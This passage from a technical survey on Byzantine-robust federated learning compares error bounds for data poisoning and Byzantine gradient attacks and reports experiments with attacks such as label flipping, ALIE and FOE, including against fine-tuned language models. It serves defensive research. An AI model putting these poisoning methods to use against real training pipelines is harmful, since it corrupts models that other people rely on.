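For training with local momentum, Peng and colleagues prove a floor of $15(f/n)^2A^2$ for the plain average and $15\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule. ρ is the largest ratio of the rule's error to the distance between the honest average and the honest vector farthest from it. In the running example with $A=\xi=1$, the plain average has a floor of 0.6. A robust rule has a floor of at least 1.67, because no rule has a ρ below 1/3 in this example.

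They also prove a lower bound of

$$\frac18\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$$

for every algorithm that does not know which workers are honest. The plain average is therefore order-optimal when $A$ is at most of the order of ξ, which is the case when workers' data differ greatly. If the honest workers have nearly the same data, ξ is close to zero and a robust rule has the lower floor.

The constants 15 and 1/8 leave a gap of a factor of 120. For exact gradients and $B=0$, the symmetric construction from the general lower bound, with outer groups of $f$ workers at $z$ and $-z$, closes it. The poisoned gradients there are $nz/h$ from the honest average, and no algorithm can guarantee an honest gradient shorter than $fz/h$. Setting $nz/h=A$ makes that gradient $(f/n)A$, which is what the plain average guarantees. The construction needs $G^2$ to be at least $f(h-f)A^2/n^2$. When $G^2$ is smaller,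 the general floor applies, and the trimmed mean reaches it. The lowest floor that any algorithm can guarantee is therefore

$$\min\left\{\Big(\frac fn\Big)^2A^2,\;\; \frac{f\,G^2}{h-f}\right\}.$$

The table gives both floors for the running example with $G^2=1$.

| Limit A on poisoned gradients | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.013 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
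| 2 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 2.89 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The trimmed mean's floor stays the same because poisoned workers can cause the largest possible error while staying close to the honest average. They only need to copy the honest majority, as in the earlier attack on the trimmed mean. With twelve of the sixteen honest workers in the majority, the copies are only 0.58 from the honest average.

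This is consistent with the general lower bound, which allows any $A$. The worst case for that bound needs poisoned gradients at a distance of $2.89\,G$, which a smaller $A$ rules out. When a fraction $p$ of the workers is poisoned, the two floors are equal at a distance of $G/\sqrt{p(1-2p)}$. This distance is at least $2.83\,G$ and rises to about $10\,G$ when 1% of the workers are poisoned.

### Experiments with flipped labels

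Peng and colleagues trained classifiers with ten workers, one poisoned. The poisoned worker changed each label $b$ to $9-b$, or to the class with the lowest probability under the current model. When each worker held one of the ten classes, the plain average was the most accurate rule on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it generally remained so with two or three poisoned workers. The measured ξ and $A$ were close with this split. When all workers had similar data, the plain average was clearly worse than the robust rules for softmax regression.

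Another test varied the differences between workers while training a small neural network on MNIST. The table gives the accuracy in percent for familiar rules and for two others, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly drops the vector farthest from the average of those left. LFighter clusters the gradients and discards the cluster that looks poisoned.

| Workers' data | Poisoned worker's labels | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
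|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | all flipped | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| Different | all flipped | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Extremely different | correct | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Extremely different | all flipped | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

The plain average was the most accurate rule only when workers' data differed extremely, and even then it did not resist the attack especially well. Flipping the labels lowered its accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean. It led mostly because robust rules lose accuracy even when nobody attacks. With slightly less extreme differences and all labels flipped, LFighter reached 94.0% accuracy and the plain average 83.1%.

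Accuracy is an imperfect measure of the honest loss here. When each worker holds images of only one digit, no honest worker has images of the poisoned worker's digit, so even a model trained with a perfect defence could not learn to recognise it.

For networks without a server, *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that robust rules do not consistently beat a weighted average.

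### When false data can imitate any gradient

In some systems, false data can do as much damage as false gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies personalised learning, in which each user $i$ has a model $\theta_i$ and a penalty $\omega\|\theta-\theta_i\|^2$ keeps it close to a common model $\theta$. Each user sends the gradient of the penalty, $2\omega(\theta-\theta_i)$. A user who can move their own model anywhere by supplying false data can therefore send any vector.

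Their theorem assumes that losses are convex and that a user who provides enough data eventually gets the personal model they want. They prove the second assumption for linear and logistic regression. If an attacker's gradients settle at a vector $g$ and steer the common model to a target $\theta_{\text{target}}$, then some data set moves the common model as close to that target as the attacker likes. To construct it, the attacker labels many examples with the model $\theta_{\text{target}}-g/(2\omega)$, whose penalty gradient at the target is $g$.

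For linear regression, a single false example is enough. Its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it, but the attacker can replace it with many examples of ordinary size.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with one attacker and ten honest users, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a model that labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with only 2,000 false images. A gradient attack with the same goal failed when the penalty was $\omega\|\theta-\theta_i\|$, without the square, because no user can then send a gradient longer than ω, which is the kind of limit that $A$ represents.

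The theorem does not cover deep networks, where different parameters can compute the same function, so a user's preferred model is not well defined. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reach a similar conclusion for neural networks by searching for data points whose gradients reproduce a malicious gradient. In a worst-case setting, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced the networks to random guessing. The small values of $A$ that Peng and colleagues measured for neural networks came from label flips alone, so they are weak evidence about attackers who can also design the inputs.

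Label attackers can also adapt during training. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an attacker who chooses new labels in every round, within a fixed budget, so that the poisoned gradient points as far as possible from a chosen direction. The limit on $A$ for softmax regression still applies to this attacker, because it holds for any labels.

### Byzantine defences against unlimited poisoning

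If nothing limits the false data, the error floor is the same, up to constants, for workers who can only corrupt their data as for Byzantine workers. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves this for losses that satisfy the PL condition, with $B=0$. Even when dishonest workers only sample from false data, no algorithm can guarantee a loss closer to the minimum than order $(f/n)\,G^2/\mu$. The trimmed mean with local momentum achieves this order against fully Byzantine workers, as long as the Byzantine fraction is bounded away from one half. The number of training steps also matches, apart from a factor of $L/\mu$ in the noise term.

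The same paper considers honest workers who have some bad data without knowing it. If $b$ of every worker's $m$ examples are false, the lowest possible floor on the loss becomes of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\Big(\frac fn\,G^2+\frac bm\,\sigma^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients of one worker's correct examples. To reach it, each worker applies a trimmed mean to its own examples' gradients before sending the result, and the server applies another to the workers' messages.

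Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, when workers' data differ greatly, corrupting a fifth of the workers does more harm than corrupting a fifth of every worker's examples. The formula gives the opposite result when examples vary more within a worker ($\sigma^2$) than gradients do between workers ($G^2$). With $\sigma^2=4$ and $G^2=1$, corrupting a fifth of every worker's examples adds four times as much to the floor as corrupting a fifth of the workers, leaving out constants.

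### Error on unseen data

All these floors concern the loss on the honest workers' training data or on the distribution from which they draw new examples at every step. When training reuses a fixed data set, the loss on unseen data can be higher than the training loss, and Byzantine workers can make this gap larger than poisoned workers can. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves this through stability, which measures how much the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. The expected gap is at most this amount.

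These results assume convex losses and a rule that averages the $n-f$ vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. With $f$ dishonest workers and $h$ honest ones, data poisoning adds an instability of order $f/h$. Byzantine workers can add at least order $\sqrt{f/(h-f)}$ when they make up a third or more of all workers. Leaving out constants, five dishonest workers among fifteen give 0.5 for data poisoning and 1 for Byzantine workers. With 499 among 1,000, the Byzantine value is about 16 times the poisoning value.

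The difference arises because Byzantine workers can react to what they observe. In the proof, they send values that make the rule discard half of the honest workers. They also watch the other messages, and if a single honest example changes, they push the model in the opposite direction. A poisoned worker has to choose its data before training starts, so a changed example can at most make the rule swap $f$ of the workers it averages.

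The effect does not appear in the floor on the training loss, because that proof depends only on how far each aggregate is from the honest gradient. Stability analysis compares two whole training runs, and its result changes because poisoned gradients still come from a smooth loss.

Boudou and colleagues also computed the error on unseen data for a constructed one-parameter problem with 15 workers. The Byzantine attack caused a larger error than the worst data poisoning for every number of dishonest workers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of the workers are dishonest, as in the running example, it is not known whether the gap is more than a constant factor.

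### Matching the attacker to the system

The Byzantine model suits systems in which participants run their own software or hardware faults can corrupt messages. When users upload data and a company trains the model, as with many recommendation systems, dishonest users can only poison data. A plain average is then a reasonable choice if dishonest users control only labels, inputs have a limited size and honest users' data differ greatly, but a poor choice if dishonest users can submit inputs or numerical targets of any size.

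Cryptography can restrict dishonest workers to corrupting their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker show that its gradient comes from a data set it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Such proofs can also show that the inputs lie within a permitted range, which helps limit $A$. They cannot show that the labels are true, so Boudou and colleagues recommend combining them with robust learning algorithms.

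The server may be able to calculate a limit on $A$ from the permitted range, but it cannot measure $G$ without knowing who is honest. Wrongly choosing the plain average can also raise the floor much more than wrongly choosing the trimmed mean. In the running example, using the trimmed mean when the plain average would be better raises the floor by at most 1/3, while using the plain average when poisoned gradients can be 20 away from the honest average raises it from 1/3 to 16.

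## Do the bounds predict what experiments measure?

Measured errors usually move in the direction the theory implies. They grow with the share of Byzantine workers and with the differences between honest workers, and local momentum reduces the part that comes from gradient noise. The size of the error is harder to predict, and the aggregation rules with the best theoretical coefficients often don't do best in tests.

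### Splitting the data and choosing an attack

Researchers usually take a public image dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR-10 and divide it unevenly among the workers. The most uneven split gives each worker images of a single class. A more flexible method draws the workers' shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. At α = 0.1 a few workers hold most of each class, and at α = 10 all workers hold similar mixtures. $G$ and $B$ depend on the model as well as the split.

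Most tests use some of these attacks:

- **Sign flipping:** each Byzantine worker sends the negative of its true gradient.
- **Label flipping:** the worker follows the protocol on data with false labels, as in the previous section.
- **A little is enough (ALIE):** the attackers send the honest average plus or minus a small multiple of the honest workers' standard deviation, which hides their vectors in the honest spread.
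- **Fall of empires (FOE),** also known as inner product manipulation: the attackers send a small negative multiple of the honest average.
- **Mimic:** all attackers copy one honest worker.

The damage depends on the data as much as on the attack. Suppose the server in the running example uses the trimmed mean, with $G^2=1$ and $B=0$, so the floor is 1/3. Consider two ways to split the data, both with variance 1. In the even split, eight honest workers have the gradient $\theta-1$ and eight have $\theta+1$. In the uneven split, twelve have $\theta+0.58$ and four have $\theta-1.73$. The table gives the squared honest gradient at which training stops.

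| Attack by four workers | Even split | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| FOE, minus half the honest average | 0 | 0.33 |
| ALIE, half a standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Mimic, copying a worker in the largest group | 0.11 | 0.33 |

FOE causes no lasting damage in the even split, because the trimmed mean discards equal numbers from both groups. In the uneven split, the error under FOE reaches the floor, because the trimmed mean discards the whole minority. An experiment therefore measures the floor only if both its data and its attack are close to the worst case.

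### The size of the floor

The one-parameter study by Ruan and colleagues, described earlier, agreed with the formula $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, but its design almost guaranteed this. The artificial rule always errs in the harmful direction, and the losses meet the dissimilarity condition with equality, so training can only settle at the value the formula gives. The study confirms the calculation but doesn't show how real rules behave on real data.

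Allouah and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in 2023 with least-squares regression, where the constants $L$ and $\mu$ can be computed exactly from the data. Twenty honest workers held one data point each, and between 1 and 19 Byzantine workers used the sign flipping, FOE, ALIE and mimic attacks. The server applied NNM and then the trimmed mean. They divided the squared aggregation error by the variance of the honest gradients at every step and for every attack, and used the largest ratio as κ. They compared the measured loss with their bound for convex losses, whose floor is $3\kappa V_*/\mu$.

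On a logarithmic scale, the bound and the measured losses had similar shapes, and the bound was most reliable when few workers were Byzantine. Above a Byzantine fraction of 1/4, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it was useless. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

The theorem's condition, $\kappa(3L_{\max}/\mu-1)\le1$, gives the same threshold. Since $L_{\max}$ is never smaller than $\mu$, $\kappa$ can be at most 1/2. No rule has a $\kappa$ below $f/(h-f)$, so the condition can hold only if $h\ge3f$, a Byzantine fraction of at most 1/4. Above that fraction, the theorem covers no rule, even if all the honest losses have the same curvature.

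Since κ was measured in the same runs as the losses, the comparison tests how aggregation errors raise the loss, but not whether the numbers of honest and Byzantine workers predict κ. The measured κ can also be much lower than the aggregation rule's true coefficient, because it reflects only the vectors that occurred in those runs.

### Estimating G and B

The constants $G$ and $B$ are harder to measure than κ, because the dissimilarity condition has to hold at every possible model. Allouah and colleagues estimated them heuristically for a linear classifier on MNIST, with ten honest workers who each held one digit. They trained a model without attackers and chose a second model far away, with every parameter equal to 10,000. They computed the honest workers' gradients at 101 points on the line between the two models. For each of 100 candidate values of $B^2$, they found the smallest $G^2$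 that satisfied the condition at all these points, and they kept the pair with the lowest error floor.

The resulting floor was far lower than the one for $B=0$. With $B=0$, $G^2$ has to cover the largest variance anywhere on the line, which was enormous. This supports the use of both constants, but the estimate has weaknesses:

- Points on a single line can only underestimate the $G^2$ that a given $B^2$ requires, so the true floor may be higher.
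- The candidates for $B^2$ stop at $(h-f)/f$, where the floor becomes infinite. The method therefore always finds a finite floor, even for a system past its breakdown point.

### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues also used the linear classifier to look for the breakdown point. Ten honest workers again held one digit each, and between one and nine Byzantine workers flipped the signs of their gradients. The server applied NNM followed by the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, whereas earlier theory had put the limit at one half.

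The later formula, $h>(1+B^2)f$, can explain this. With ten honest workers, four is the smallest number of attackers that makes up more than a quarter of all workers. No algorithm has a guarantee against four attackers if $B^2$ is 1.5 or more, or against three if $B^2$ is 2.33 or more. A $B^2$ between these two values would fit the observed threshold. The heuristic for $B^2$ cannot confirm this, because its range ends at the breakdown point for each number of attackers.

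The proven guarantee for the trimmed mean after NNM holds only for much smaller $B^2$, below 0.72 with one attacker and below 0.09 with three. The observed threshold was therefore closer to the lower bound for all algorithms than to the upper bound for the rule in use. However, the failure of four rules against one attack does not show that every algorithm would fail.

### Noise and differences between workers

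In the attack-free tests described earlier, Ruan and colleagues examined gradient noise and differences between workers separately. They also ran tests that combined both with an attack, in which four of the 17 workers were Byzantine and used sign flipping, label flipping or ALIE. On MNIST, they trained a network with 159,000 parameters on batches of one image, with α = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-20, a small network, on batches of four images, with α = 0.5.

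Momentum reduced the training loss and improved the accuracy in every scenario, but there was always a gap to the oracle that averages only honest workers. The theory implies this pattern, since momentum removes $\sigma^2$ from the floor but leaves $G^2$.

The experiments match the bounds only in direction. The tests measured loss and accuracy, while the theorem for neural networks bounds the squared gradient. Ruan and colleagues did not compare the remaining gap with $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Momentum may also have worked outside the theorem's conditions. The best possible κ for this system is 4/9, so the condition $\kappa B^2<1/56$ requires $B^2$ below 0.04, which is unlikely for data as uneven as α = 0.1.

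The MNIST tests also kept the momentum parameter β at 0.9 instead of moving it towards 1. This leaves up to a tenth of $\sigma^2$ in the floor, so noise may account for a little of the remaining gap.

### Which aggregation rules do best?

The best-known comparisons of aggregation rules date from 2020 to 2023. In the mimic experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, described earlier, bucketing in pairs raised accuracy on uneven data from 37% to 53% for Krum, from 64% to 79% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 79% to 91% for the geometric median.

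The theorem for Krum with bucketing did not cover this case, because five of the 13 averages may contain a Byzantine vector. Bucketing probably helped anyway because the theory treats any average with a Byzantine member as arbitrary, while under the mimic attack such an average still consists of honest gradients, one of which is a copy.

Centred clipping reached 92% even without bucketing, close to the plain average's 93%, although its published coefficient was the worst in the earlier comparison for twenty workers. Karimireddy and colleagues still recommended it for practical use, with a clipping radius set by a simple rule.

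The original tests of NNM used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and five attacks: ALIE, FOE, sign flipping, label flipping and mimic. The workers trained a network on MNIST with α = 0.1 and local momentum. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent under its most damaging attack. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
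| Krum | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 27 | 43 | 79 |
| Geometric median | 58 | 40 | 75 |

NNM gave the best worst case for every rule, although it raises their proven bounds at this size, as it does with twenty workers.

Exact coefficients do not rank the rules correctly either. With 17 workers and four attackers, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 4/9, the lowest possible, while the geometric median's is at least 1.6, by the argument that gave 9/7 for twenty workers. Yet the geometric median's worst accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher, probably because the trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. With very uneven data, only a few workers have large gradients for a particular digit's parameters, and the trimmed mean repeatedly discards them.

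Rankings can depend heavily on the attack. Bucketing raised the geometric median's accuracy from 58% to 91% under sign flipping but lowered it from 92% to 40% under ALIE. Bucketing in pairs leaves nine averages, four of which may be corrupted. ALIE exploits this larger Byzantine share, but the mimic attack hardly does.

### Stronger attacks since 2025

The accuracy under the most damaging attack in a test is only an upper limit on the accuracy in the true worst case. ALIE and FOE both have a strength setting, and the most harmful value depends on the defence. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) trained a linear classifier on MNIST with 40 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and tested attacks tuned to the aggregation rule alone and attacks tuned to the rule together with NNM.

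| Federated averaging with | Worst accuracy without NNM | With NNM, FOE tuned to the rule alone | With NNM, FOE tuned to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 42% | 77% | 59% |
| Krum | 24% | 73% | 50% |

NNM still helped, but tuning the attack removed about half of its apparent gain. The original NNM results should therefore not count as a lower limit on accuracy under other attacks.

*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reached a similar conclusion. When ALIE and FOE were adjusted to the larger variance of gradients that arises when workers hold different data, these old attacks often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum, two attacks designed for such data. This agrees with the theory, in which the possible error grows with the variance. The paper warns that poorly calibrated attacks may make defenses seem more secure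 than they are.

The choice of attacks can also hide differences between defences. In the MNIST comparison in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), all the rules performed about equally well under ALIE, label flipping and mimic, but under FOE several median-like rules did much worse than the paper's new method. Accuracy also fell as the workers' data became more different. *ByzFL* (2025) describes a software library of common attacks, aggregation rules and preprocessing steps, which makes it easier to run the same tests on every defence.

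*ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) tested rules with 10 to 100 clients, of whom 10% to 30% were Byzantine. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1, most existing rules fell to about 10% accuracy under the worst attack, which is chance level for ten classes, while the new rule kept the model useful. The new rule gives more weight to vectors that are close to many others, but less to vectors whose nearest neighbours are almost identical, since colluding attackers often send near-copies. Attackers who varied their messages as much as honest workers do could pass this check, so the result does not conflict with the lower bounds.

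### Larger models

Most of these tests use small models. The networks in the *ProDiGy* experiments have 1.3 and 1.7 million parameters, and ResNet-20 has fewer.

*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* also fine-tunes RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. Each client measures how the loss changes along a random direction known to everyone and sends the server a single number per step. The server takes the trimmed mean of these numbers. With three Byzantine clients among twelve and α = 1, the worst attack reduced accuracy by about 1% on classifying sentence sentiment and by 7–8% on two other language tasks.

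Further tests on the sentiment task used FOE and α = 0.1. With 16 clients, accuracy hardly changed when the number of attackers rose from two to four, but it was clearly lower with six. The best possible κ is 0.17 for two attackers, 0.5 for four and 1.5 for six, so a sharp decline as attackers approach half of the clients fits the theory. With a quarter of the clients Byzantine, robustness improved as the number of clients grew, which the guaranteed floor does not explain because it depends only on the Byzantine fraction. The improvement may come from less gradient noise, or from random splits rarely producing the worst case in larger systems.

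In *FeedSign* (2025), clients send one bit per step, so an attacker cannot send an extreme value. With one Byzantine client out of five, the method kept its accuracy when fine-tuning ViT-large, an image model with about 300 million parameters. A comparable method without the one-bit limit failed completely. A test with one attacker gives little information about how the error depends on $f$ or $h$.

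*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) considers fine-tuning in which the language model stays fixed and participants train only small added matrices. The vectors they send are therefore shorter, but there are also fewer parameters available to fit every honest worker at once.

The largest experiments here do not use robust aggregation. *SENTINEL* (2026) covers training in which different workers hold different layers of a model, and it detects malicious workers by checking their results. Its tests included a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on 64 workers and a system of 256 workers with six malicious workers in each group of 16. Training continued much as it did without attackers. These experiments show that large-scale training can work despite many malicious workers, but they do not test bounds based on κ, $G$ and $B$.

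### Real differences between workers

Dividing one labelled dataset among workers also limits what a test can show about $G$. Each MNIST image has the same label whichever worker holds it, so a large enough model can bring $G$ close to zero. The differences between workers then act mainly through $B$. $G$ would stay above zero if, for example, the workers were hospitals that diagnosed identical symptoms differently.

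According to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), very few studies test Byzantine attacks on data with real differences between institutions. FLamby, a collection of medical datasets naturally divided between hospitals, includes no attacks, and most comparisons of defences use artificial splits.
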